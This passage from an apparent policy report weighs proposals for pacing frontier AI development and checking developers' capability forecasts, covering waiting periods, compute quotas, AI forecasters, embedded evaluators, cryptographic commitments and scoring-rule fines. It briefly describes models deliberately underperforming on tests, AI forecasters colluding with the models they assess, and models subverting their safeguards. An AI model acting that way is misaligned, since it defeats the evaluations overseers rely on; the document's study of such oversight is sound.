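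The waiting period, by contrast, needs no forecast, because it creates lead time after every large advance, whether or not anyone predicted it. Amodei recommends that the law require 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic has adopted 14 days for itself. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) takes the difference as a sign of pressure from investors. OpenAI needed almost four weeks to make Astra safe enough for release by its own standards. If safeguards against self-improving AI took as long, a 14-day wait would be too short, but a 60-day wait would be enough. Neither would give enough time to a regulator that needs six months.

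Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Amodei calls the 14 days an experiment and may lengthen it. The experiment began weeks after Anthropic said it had met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research. So even a company that defined the threshold in advance chose one of its main responses after crossing it.

A developer could avoid the waiting period by improving a model in many small steps, so that no version is "significantly more capable" than the one before. To prevent this, the regulator would have to compare each new version with the last one that completed the waiting period, rather than with the most recent release.

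### Limits on how companies use AI

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposes several rules on what companies do with their computers and models. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) proposes starting with a temporary pause on improving frontier models. The government would then choose between two longer-lasting rules.

One proposed rule would require companies to use at least, say, 70% of their computation to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research whose code and results they publish. That leaves 5% for everything else, including secret work on better models. The government would measure capabilities, perhaps with the Epoch Capabilities Index and some private tests, and adjust the minimums in response. Small adjustments would have a large effect, since raising the 70% minimum to 72% would cut the remainder from 5% to 3%. With a forecast,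 the government could make that change before the index rose too far.

A company might try to pass off capability research as safety research. Compulsory publication discourages this, because rivals would get the results. The index is easier to game, because a company can deliberately score below what its model can do. Keeping the tests private stops developers from training on the questions but doesn't prevent deliberate underperformance.

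The alternative rule would let companies automate AI research only with models that finished training at least a set time earlier, perhaps nine months. That wait is at least three times as long as Amodei's, and it would give a regulator with a six-month lead time a comfortable margin without any forecast. Companies could get around the rule by continuing to update an old model, so the rule would have to specify how much new training restarts the wait.

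Lifland and colleagues would ideally limit risk itself, with outside assessors enforcing the limit. In their example, companies "must incur less than 1% existential risk per month", meaning the risk of a catastrophe such as human extinction. A company that used its whole allowance every month would run a risk of about 11% over a year. Unlike a limit on capability, a risk limit would reward a company for choosing safer methods. Lifland and colleagues admit that a risk limit depends on subjective judgements, so it is more vulnerable to a malicious or incompetent government.

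Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, on the same group's blog, objects to letting a company proceed once it has convinced auditors that its model is safe. He compares this to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, when the brakes may be weaker than the driver thinks. The rule for acting within the lead time partly answers this objection, since the forecast determines when the braking starts. But Westover also argues that nobody yet knows how to make a convincing case that a dangerously capable model is safe, so auditors would have to rely on loose judgements while under great pressure to approve. This is a serious problem for OpenAI's promise to demonstrate safeguards before each threshold, and for Amodei's fifth principle.

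The Institute for Progress (IFP) proposes a milder consequence. The government would set thresholds for risky kinds of automated AI research. If a company exceeded one, the government would give it incentives to move computation and staff to other work, such as running existing models and building new applications. Doing this needlessly would cause much less harm than a needless pause, so by the rule above the trigger could be lower.

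### Regulation triggered by a forecast

The proposal that relies most on forecasts, Abaluck's *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (2026), would get them from a set of AI models run by a government agency or its contractor, rather than from the developer. The models would have read-only access to every frontier developer's code, training runs and research notes. Each model would independently estimate the chance of particular disasters over the next 1, 3, 6 and 12 months if the company carried on as planned. A high enough chance would trigger a pause and a human audit. Work would resume once the forecast risk of resuming had fallen and stayed down for a fixed period.

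That last condition is a good idea for any forecast-based rule. Without it, a forecast that moved back and forth between 16% and 18% would switch a 17% trigger on and off every few weeks.

Abaluck wants the questions to be as precise as a betting contract. In one of his examples, forecasters assume that OpenAI deploys a future GPT-7 to the public before June 2028 without enhanced protection against biological misuse. They then estimate the chance that, by June 2029, an AI-assisted biological incident kills at least a million people, with access to GPT-7 as a substantial cause. Nobody can check a forecaster's accuracy on events that rare, so the forecasters would also predict more frequent ones, such as release dates and the test scores of unreleased models.

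This way, the developer doesn't choose the number and can't act on its incentive to disclose 10% instead of 30%. It can still influence the number by keeping evidence out of the files, and Abaluck proposes heavy penalties for concealment, including criminal liability. He also worries that the AI forecasters could collude with the models they assess, so he would use forecasters from several makers and keep the forecasters' identities from the companies. To protect trade secrets, the forecasters would run on isolated computers and release only probabilities and a sealed explanation for the regulator.

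Abaluck analyzed a public forecasting benchmark and found that the best AI models are now about as accurate as the median member of the public who took part, but still less accurate than superforecasters. He would add superforecasters' predictions until the models catch up. Inside information might more than make up for the difference, but nobody has tested that.

Abaluck doesn't specify a trigger. He says only that a risk of extinction above 10% within a year would demand immediate action, which is slightly less than the risk a company could accumulate in a year under the AI Futures Project's example of 1% a month. He suggests that the headline figure might be the highest of the separate risks, but this could understate the overall risk. If five independent disasters each had an 8% chance, the headline figure would be 8%, while the chance of at least one would be 34%.

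He also concedes that a regulator would ideally know how much each possible response would reduce the risk. A forecast that assumes nothing changes can show that some action is needed, but not which one. The simple rule had the same gap, since safeguards begun today could help with only 22 of the 30 points.

| Proposal | What it limits or measures | Figure suggested | How a developer could game it |
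| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pachocki | Pretraining loss, with other measurements | New capabilities expected at 0.68–0.70, no limit set | Raise the loss on the test text, or improve the model after pretraining |
| Amodei, waiting period | Use of new models to improve the next ones | 60–90 days | Improve models in small steps |
| Lifland and colleagues, computation | Shares of computation | 70% for customers, 25% for open safety work | Relabel research, or hold models back on tests |
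| Lifland and colleagues, older models | Age of models used in AI research | About 9 months | Keep updating an old model |
| Lifland and colleagues, risk | Risk as judged by outside assessors | 1% a month, as an example | Look for lenient assessors |
| Abaluck | Outside forecasts of disasters | None, but act at once above 10% a year for extinction | Keep evidence out of the files |

### Who has the power to move a threshold

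None of these proposals is law. Existing legal thresholds are mostly based on amounts of computation, and the EU can change its thresholds more easily than California can change its own.

Article 51(3) of the AI Act lets the European Commission amend the 10^25 threshold, and add benchmarks and other indicators, to keep up with developments such as better algorithms and more efficient hardware. It makes these changes through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU have three months to object and can extend this by three more. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. It considers factors such as the model's benchmark results and number of users. The developer can ask for a reassessment after six months.

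Designating models individually suits a surprisingly capable small model, and changing the threshold by delegated act suits a steady trend. It is less clear whether the Commission should raise or lower the threshold. Better training methods are a reason to lower it if it is meant to catch every model with a certain ability, but the hundreds of models that may soon exceed it are a reason to raise it if it is meant to catch only the few at the frontier. The Commission can't use a delegated act to change the risk tiers under the Code of Practice, because the companies define those themselves.

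California's SB 53 gives no agency the power to change its 10^26 threshold. The state's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and recommend changes to the legislature. Most new California laws take effect on the first of January after they pass, so a recommendation made this winter would normally change the threshold in January 2028. An urgent bill can take effect immediately, but it needs a two-thirds vote in each house.

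A regulator's lead time includes the time it takes to pass a rule and put safeguards in place. If a new rule takes a year to pass and safeguards take another six months, legislators have to act on the chance that a model will cross the threshold within 18 months. Developers have not shown any advantage over outside forecasters that far ahead.

A federal law could also prevent states from setting stricter thresholds. Amodei says that a federal bill should instead be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should be free to go further in most areas. Mowshowitz quotes this passage with approval.

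## How outsiders can check a disclosed forecast

If a regulator treats a disclosed forecast of 10% as 18% because the company's real figure might be 30%, it is guessing how honest the company is. Outsiders with enough access could replace part of that guess with evidence. They would have four tasks, each requiring different access.

| Task | What the outsider examines | Access needed | What it could reveal about the 10% |
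| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Confirm the inputs | Training logs, test results, computing contracts | The company's complete records, and billing data from its suppliers | Evidence that is false or missing |
| Rerun the method | Data, code and the judgement behind each step | The full working, if necessary on the company's own computers | That the evidence supports a higher number |
| Compare the forecast with the company's plans | Board papers, budgets, what staff say in interviews | Close to an employee's | That managers plan around 30% |
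| Test the model | The finished model, including versions that only staff can use | Several weeks with the model, before release | Whether the model crossed the threshold |

The developer in the example would probably pass a check on its inputs, because its training results are real, but anyone who read its planning documents would find the 30% figure. An honest developer with true inputs and a sound method could still make a sincere forecast that turns out to be wrong.

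### Confirming the inputs

Computing power is one of the easier inputs to check, because developers rent much of it from cloud companies that keep billing records. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) finds that the EU, the United States and the UK have all relied on figures that developers report themselves, and that none of the three has an independent technical way to confirm them.

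Ansari rates 20 mechanisms by how soon they could work. Cloud providers' billing records, which show how many chips a customer used and for how long, could work now. Meters built into the chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough, so they probably won't help check any forecast made this decade.

Suppose a developer bases its 10% on a training run of 5 × 10^26 operations, but its cloud provider has reserved 400,000 chips for it for ten weeks. If each chip performs 2.5 × 10^20 operations a week, together they could perform 10^27, twice the stated size. The developer may have a good explanation, such as other experiments that need half the chips, but an outsider would need the developer's own logs of which job ran on which chips to check it. Each cloud provider's billing records also cover only that provider, and they miss any chips the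 developer owns. Electricity use can reveal a large computing job in a private data centre, but Ansari points out that a climate simulation can look much the same.

An outsider checking a forecast needs all the training logs and test results, which exist only inside the company. A developer that trained 60 small models and reported only the 40 with favorable results would pass a check on each of those 40. An evaluator could guard against this by starting from the computing logs, which should list every job, and asking for the result of each.

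### Rerunning the method

Outsiders can rerun a forecast by applying the company's stated method to its data and checking whether they get the same number. The check is more useful if they also vary the choices that a reasonable person could have made differently.

METR did a similar check at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026, when it estimated how much faster the company was improving its models than before. Anyone forecasting Anthropic's next model needs to know this, though it isn't itself a forecast. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR used Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index and found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other defensible choices in the analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from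 every developer, the figure was 1.4.

One of Anthropic's thresholds applies at twice the earlier rate, so careful analysts with the same data could put the company on either side of it. The imaginary developer's 30% forecast leaves similar room for disagreement, because moving each of the three estimates behind it by ten points gave results from 18% to 44%. An evaluator who reran the calculation couldn't show that a disclosed 20% was wrong, but could show that 10% was lower than the evidence supports.

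Some evidence is too weak to support any number. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. Part of the evidence was a survey of staff about how they used the models. METR thought the survey showed little about the level of risk because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions, and because METR's earlier research had found it difficult to get calibrated answers to such surveys. The forecast in the sample explanation, whose last step is a poll of six security staff, would face the same criticism.

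Evaluators can also review a method while the company is still developing it. METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's method for assessing the risks of gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, and OpenAI published which recommendations it had followed and why. OpenAI asked METR to delete a reference to an unpublished draft, but METR's conclusions didn't change. Early review would suit forecasts well, because a company that accepts a method before seeing the forecast has weaker grounds for objecting to the method afterwards.

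### Finding out what the company believes

METR's work at Anthropic also uncovered a difference between a public and a private statement. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic told the public in August 2026 that AI was speeding up its research but hadn't yet doubled the pace. In a private version of the report, the company's central estimate was slightly under a factor of two, and it said an overall figure above two was "plausible". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

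This is much milder than disclosing 10% while planning around 30%. The public statement matched Anthropic's central estimate, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic did not disclose how close this important call was. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models in use in mid-July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Readers of the public version had little reason to suspect this, and METR could see it only because Anthropic had shared the private version.

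A developer's budget can be evidence of what it expects, even if nobody wrote down a probability. Suppose early safeguards would cost the developer $100 million, and lacking them when a model crossed the threshold would cost it $500 million. Buying them early makes financial sense only if the chance of crossing is above 20%. A company that disclosed a 10% chance and then bought them would need to explain why. It might just be cautious, so the evaluator would also need the cost estimates its managers had at the time.

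Interviews are probably the best source, as long as the evaluator chooses whom to talk to and asks each person separately. Bot Mutiny reports about fifteen interviews in METR's investigation of Anthropic. If eight of the ten people closest to the next training run privately gave figures between 25% and 40%, the company would find it hard to defend a disclosed forecast of 10% as its honest view.

### Testing the finished model

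Once the model exists, testers can find out whether it crossed the threshold, but they have often had little time. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* lists about one week for METR's work on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, two weeks for its work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and eight days for SecureBio, a biosecurity group, on GPT-5.5. A week may be enough to show that a model can break into a well-defended system. If the model fails, though, a week leaves considerable doubt about whether the testers drew out its full ability.

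The tests also tend to come late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version shortly before release could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. The sample forecast counts a model even if only the company's own staff can use it, so a tester who arrives just before release might not record a crossing until months after it happened.

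A developer that knows a test's questions can train its model to pass or fail them. Secure computation can prevent this by letting a tester run a private test on a private model without either side seeing the other's material. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a confidential biosecurity benchmark whose secure computation took just over a minute. Researchers at Google DeepMind wrote that Google can't see the evaluator's prompts, and expected this privacy to matter most for cybersecurity tests and tests by governments.

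These checks work only if the company takes part. Ruberry (2026) reports in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that in September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model at the time to a leading British AI safety institute. People in Britain feared that the US government would end up as the only one reviewing frontier models. Ansari notes that the UK's AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with their developers, without a legal mandate. Whatever Anthropic's reasons, a developer under such an arrangement can decline when it expects an embarrassing result.

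Even a perfect test of whether a model crosses the threshold gives limited evidence of whether the developer's forecast was sincere. Suppose a developer discloses a 10% chance of crossing, and the regulator thinks there is a 40% chance that the developer's real estimate is 30%. The regulator should raise that 40% to 67% if the model crosses the threshold, but lower it only to 34% if it doesn't.

### Sealing a forecast with a fingerprint

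To score a forecast, outsiders have to know what it was. A company that keeps its forecast secret for a year could change it before publishing. In 1676 the English scientist Robert Hooke solved a similar problem by publishing his law of springs as an anagram of its Latin wording. Two years later he revealed the wording, and anyone could check that its letters matched the anagram, which showed that he'd had the idea in 1676.

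The modern version is a cryptographic commitment:

1. The company writes its dated forecast in a file, with the question, the probability and the reasoning, and adds a long random number.
2. It runs the file through a hash function, a public procedure that turns any file into a short fingerprint. One called SHA-256 gives 64 characters. Changing a single comma produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same one.
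3. It publishes the fingerprint somewhere it can't alter later, such as a newspaper or the regulator's website.
4. When the forecast is no longer sensitive, it publishes the file, including the random number.
5. Anyone can run the file through SHA-256 and see whether the fingerprints match.

Without the random number, a rival that knew the standard wording of the company's forecasts could work out the forecast in less than a second by trying every whole percentage from 0% to 100%.

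A match proves that the file existed when the company published the fingerprint and that nobody has changed it since. It doesn't prove that the company believed the forecast. The developer in the example could seal 10% as easily as 30%. It could also seal both in separate files and later reveal whichever looked better. A regulator could prevent the company from choosing between files by numbering the fingerprints, allowing one for each question and setting a date by which the company has to reveal every file.

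If a company published a fingerprint of its forecast but missed that date for releasing the file, suspicion would be better justified than if it had never published a forecast. One reason a regulator can't safely treat silence as bad news is that the developer may not have a forecast, and a published fingerprint removes most of that doubt.

Abaluck's proposal for AI forecasts has a related feature, since his AI forecasters would give the regulator sealed explanations. A company can fingerprint a text file with free software in a few minutes. Cryptographic tools for proving how a company trained a model are much harder to build, and Ansari puts them among the least mature of the 20 mechanisms.

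Sealing would be most useful for internal documents. If the company published one fingerprint every month covering all its planning papers, an inspector arriving two years later could tell whether the memo with the 30% forecast had been removed or changed. The company could also publish its probability straight away and seal only the sensitive parts of the explanation, such as the size of the training run.

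### METR inside Anthropic

Comparing a forecast with a company's plans requires someone inside the company. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give a METR team employee-like access. Outside assessors who work inside a developer with such access are called embedded evaluators. The team has six people, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic supplies their equipment and workspace. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) explains that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions, but it can require redactions.

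Earlier outside reviews were done on weaker terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, relied only on Anthropic's internal risk report. Anthropic could have blocked publication but made no redactions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes an earlier pilot with several companies, any of which could withdraw partway through for any reason.

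METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows what the newer terms allow. METR published its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted what METR called "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", explaining that it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers can't check whether they would have interpreted it the same way.

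Capability forecasts aren't a stated subject of METR's work at Anthropic, but the study covered two related topics, the pace of progress and a threshold. People with employee-like access might well see the company's forecasts. If METR did check one, the public would probably see METR's conclusion but not the forecast's inputs, because Anthropic gives computing and training information as examples of what it can't share publicly.

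### OpenAI's four assessors

After Amodei promised embedded evaluators in September, Sam Altman promised "employee-like access" at OpenAI. In November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks all four are good choices and is happy that the programme exists, but finds it doesn't meet Altman's commitment.

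In the pilot described in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce staff have six weeks from early December with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can also see selected alignment tests and many transcripts from training and testing. Transluce says this access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access, and Transluce can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

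Apollo Research says in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that it has six people at OpenAI for four months. It will look for signs that models try to undermine their own safeguards or those of later models.

| Evaluator | Subject | Limits on what it can publish |
| --- | --- | --- |
| METR, at Anthropic | Risk assessments, including the pace of AI research | Anthropic can require redactions but has no veto |
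| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Whether models subvert their safeguards, and whether OpenAI would notice | OpenAI can request redactions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| METR, at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and a planned test of its monitoring | OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Transluce, at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |
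| Goodfire, at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | OpenAI redacts confidential information, and its own researchers are the main audience |

None of OpenAI's four assignments is to check capability forecasts. METR's access to intermediate versions of a model from the largest run would be valuable for that purpose, because those versions show how fast the model is improving, but OpenAI agreed to the access for a study of misbehaviour. Transluce's rule about internal-only models would be a serious problem for anyone checking forecasts, because an assessor who found that a model had crossed a threshold inside the company couldn't tell the public until OpenAI released the model. Transluce gives its unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but not to any regulator.

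The rules on talking to staff matter even more for finding out what a company believes. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of a safety research group, complained that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to talk to other employees. It added that this kind of work has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

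Mowshowitz quotes another of Apollo's conditions, which bars it from publishing what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If three researchers told Apollo that the real forecast was 30%, Apollo could publish that figure only if OpenAI confirmed it or Apollo found the memo recording it. Otherwise, Apollo could report only that OpenAI had declined to confirm the figure and explain how this limited its conclusions.

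### Whistleblowers and the OpenAI dismissals

Employees can also go to the authorities on their own, and California's SB 53 relies heavily on them to do so. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), ARI argues that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and leaves enforcement to press reports, whistleblowers' tips and the attorney general's suspicions. Kwon and Casper found no whistleblower protection in New York's RAISE Act.

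A whistleblower would be useful in this example because one person with the memo could settle the matter. But perhaps only a dozen people know a company's internal forecast, so managers could easily guess who had talked. Legal protection matters more to an employee who expects to be identified.

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The two sides disagree about why, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on sensitive information. It said the firings were unrelated to safety concerns or speaking out. The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job,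 and that he was told the problem was how he had communicated with it. NPR describes him as OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators that investigated the Hugging Face attack.

Outsiders can't tell from these accounts who is right. Companies need rules about confidential information, and an employee can break them while talking to an evaluator. But the three wrote in a letter that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. Even if OpenAI's account is correct, a researcher who is unsure which conversations the company permits will probably say less. An agreement on embedded evaluators could reduce that uncertainty by saying in writing that any employee may answer any question about a forecast.

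### California's attempts to add verification

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, gives advice on putting SB 53 into practice. Under the law, California trusts developers to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and government bodies can then verify their claims. The report recommends that California strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem", meaning the organisations and people able to check those claims. It also recommends that California ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

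A stronger group of assessors would help with every task in the table, but none of this advice is specifically about forecasts, which SB 53 doesn't require. The report's emphasis on verification is also in tension with ARI's complaint and with Kwon and Casper's finding that SB 53 has no independent verification mechanism.

In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed laws that set up a framework for independent verification organisations and a register of AI auditors (StateScoop, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, 2026). A newer bill, the Assure Act, would place outside safety auditors in major AI companies and extend the state's rules to more companies and to model development (Washenko, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*, 2026). Covering development matters for forecasts because they concern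 models that a company is still developing or hasn't started.

### Cost, secrecy and dependence

Checking a forecast takes skilled people a long time. METR's study of Anthropic's pace occupied the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks and answered one main question about one company. At that rate, checking five developers twice a year would take about six full-time staff. The money for this is manageable. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, which is less than ten hours of Anthropic's revenue at its August rate. It is harder to find people who understand frontier training and don't work for a frontier developer.

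Time is a bigger problem for the regulator. In the example, work on safeguards must start by the end of month two. An eleven-week check that began when the company filed its forecast would finish about two weeks too late. Evaluators already inside the company could check a new forecast much faster, which is one of the better arguments for keeping them there all year.

Companies also have good reasons for secrecy. *Position* (2025), a paper on privacy in outside testing, notes that a model's weights can cost tens of millions of dollars to train and that governments increasingly treat protecting them as a national security issue. Each outside organisation with access is another target for thieves. METR had two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed METR's systems, though METR believes they got nothing sensitive. OpenAI provides on-site devices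 for Transluce's staff, which should reduce that risk.

An evaluator can check a forecast in private and publish only a short verdict, such as "the company's planning documents give between 25% and 35%". This would reveal very little to a rival about training methods. But Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, because outsiders can't otherwise tell a good investigation from a friendly one. She also thinks that talk of verification is premature, since companies' safety claims are too vague to verify or disprove. A forecast with a precise question, a date and a probability is less vague than most safety claims. Her argument for publishing evidence is strongest for reruns of the forecasting method, where experts may disagree, and weaker for checking whether a memo contains the number 30. A law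 could also give the regulator the unredacted version, so that the officials who have to act could see commercial secrets while the public could not.

The harshest objection is that embedded evaluators depend on the company that hosts them. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not one because it has too few staff, is too close to the people it assesses, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw under the rules for financial auditors. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisors.

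Similar worries apply at OpenAI. Mowshowitz writes that Goodfire's assignment looks a lot like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion before Goodfire turned it down. People also move between the few organisations in the field. Of those who worked on the Carnegie report, one writer has since joined Anthropic, another joined the California office that receives SB 53's confidential summaries, and an adviser joined OpenAI.

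METR's record is the best evidence that an evaluator can criticize a developer that gives it access. It took no payment from Anthropic for its study of the company's pace. It published its view that the February risk report didn't adequately support the report's conclusion, and its finding that the company's models might already have crossed a threshold. But METR can't make Anthropic renew its access after such criticism, or make a less cooperative developer grant access at all. The Assure Act could change this in California if it gives auditors a legal right to access, and Amodei has asked for federal law to provide for embedded evaluators.

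## Tying rewards and penalties to forecast accuracy

Even without access to a company, an evaluator can wait and see whether the company's model crosses the threshold. A regulator could then charge the developer according to how far off its forecast was, so that an honest forecast would cost the least. No AI law does this yet, but bank regulators and regulators of British energy networks have tied money to companies' own estimates. Both have had trouble with estimates that favored the companies making them.

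### Scoring a single forecast

Under a proper scoring rule, a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting what it believes. The best-known example is the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, so lower is better. If r is the forecast probability, the score is (1 − r)² when the event happens and r² when it doesn't.

A forecaster who believes the chance is q therefore expects a score of

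q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r² = q(1 − q) + (r − q)²

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the reported forecast. The second is zero only when the forecaster reports its true belief. The table applies this to the developer that believes the probability is 30%.

| Report | Score if the model crosses | Score if it doesn't | Expected score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| 19% | 0.66 | 0.04 | 0.22 |
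| 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Squaring the gap between forecast and outcome gives the developer a reason to report the probability it believes. If the regulator used the plain gap, a developer that believed the probability of a crossing was 30% would expect a score of 0.42 for reporting 30% and 0.30 for reporting 0%. Since lower scores are better, it would do best to say that a crossing was impossible.

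To turn the score into a fine, the regulator multiplies it by an amount of money. Suppose that disclosing 10% saves the developer $50 million in safeguards. Honesty improves its expected score by only 0.04, so the fine has to exceed $50 million ÷ 0.04, or $1.25 billion per point, before honesty pays. (A point here is the whole distance from a perfect score of 0 to the worst possible score of 1.)

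At that scale, an honest developer would pay $612.5 million if the model crossed and $112.5 million if it didn't, or $262.5 million on average. The regulator could refund the average as a flat payment without weakening the incentive, as long as the payment didn't depend on the report.

The 20% trigger causes a worse problem, because the developer can avoid it without going as low as 10%. Reporting 19% saves the same $50 million and worsens the expected score by only 0.012, so the fine would have to exceed $4.1 billion per point of score to deter it. A developer that believed the probability was 21% could avoid the trigger by lowering its forecast two percentage points, and deterring that would take a fine of $125 billion per point of score. But disclosing 19% instead of 21% does little harm, because acting and waiting cost about the same near the trigger. The regulator therefore mainly needs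 to deter larger understatements.

### Ofgem's menu for energy networks

Ofgem regulates the companies that own Britain's electricity and gas networks. Each is a monopoly in its area, so every few years Ofgem sets an allowance for how much the company may spend at its customers' expense. A company that spends less than its allowance keeps part of the difference, which gives it a reason to forecast higher costs than it expects.

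Ofgem designed its information quality incentive (IQI) to remove that reason. The CMA's *British Gas Trading Limited*, a ruling by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority on an appeal against Ofgem, explains the version that Ofgem used for the electricity distribution companies' 2015–2023 budgets. Ofgem made its own estimate of each company's efficient costs, which the scheme treats as 100. The company's forecast, as a percentage of that estimate, then determined three things:

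- The allowance, which was three quarters Ofgem's estimate and one quarter the company's forecast.
- The share of any underspend that the company kept, or of any overspend that it had to bear. This was 60% for a forecast of 100 and fell by half a percentage point for each extra point of forecast.
- An upfront payment, which was 1.7 for a forecast of 100 and turned into a penalty for forecasts above about 110.

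The company's result was its share times (allowance − actual spending), plus the upfront payment. Here is the published row for a company that expects to spend exactly 100, and does so:

| Forecast | Allowance | Company's share | Gain from underspending | Upfront payment | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90 | 97.5 | 65% | −1.6 | 3.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 100.0 | 60% | 0.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 110 | 102.5 | 55% | 1.4 | 0.1 | 1.5 |
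| 120 | 105.0 | 50% | 2.5 | −1.8 | 0.7 |
| 130 | 107.5 | 45% | 3.4 | −3.9 | −0.6 |

The company does best by forecasting honestly because of the upfront payment, without which it would do best by forecasting 130. An honest forecast is also best for companies that expect to spend other amounts. A company that expects to spend 90 wants to keep a large share of its savings, so it picks the terms that go with a low forecast. One that expects to spend 120 would rather bear a small share of its overspending and accept the penalty.

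The scheme is closely related to the Brier score, since a wrong forecast in this table costs the company about 0.0025 times the square of the gap between forecast and spending. Halving the gap from 20 to 10 cuts the penalty from 1% of Ofgem's estimate to 0.25%. On a budget of £1 billion, a company could exaggerate its forecast by £100 million and lose about £2.5 million.

### What the energy companies did

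All five groups of electricity companies that went through this process forecast more than Ofgem's final estimate, by between 4% and 13%. UK Power Networks, which forecast 13% more, received an upfront penalty of £31.5 million. But if it spent only what Ofgem thought necessary, it would still make a net gain of £75 million.

In a March 2018 consultation, Ofgem reported that these companies' forecasts had been 15% higher on average than the amounts they were on course to spend. In gas distribution the figure was over 20%. Ofgem estimated that the electricity companies could have earned roughly £100 million more if their forecasts had been closer to their spending, a quarter of what they expected to earn from the IQI and cost sharing together.

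Part of the gap has innocent explanations. Ofgem's *Incentives on business plans and totex submissions* (2018) acknowledges that the companies may have found real savings. Prices for things like labour and materials also rose less than expected. Nobody knows how high the forecasts would have been without the IQI. But random errors should have put some sectors' forecasts below their spending, and Ofgem describes the forecasts as systematically high.

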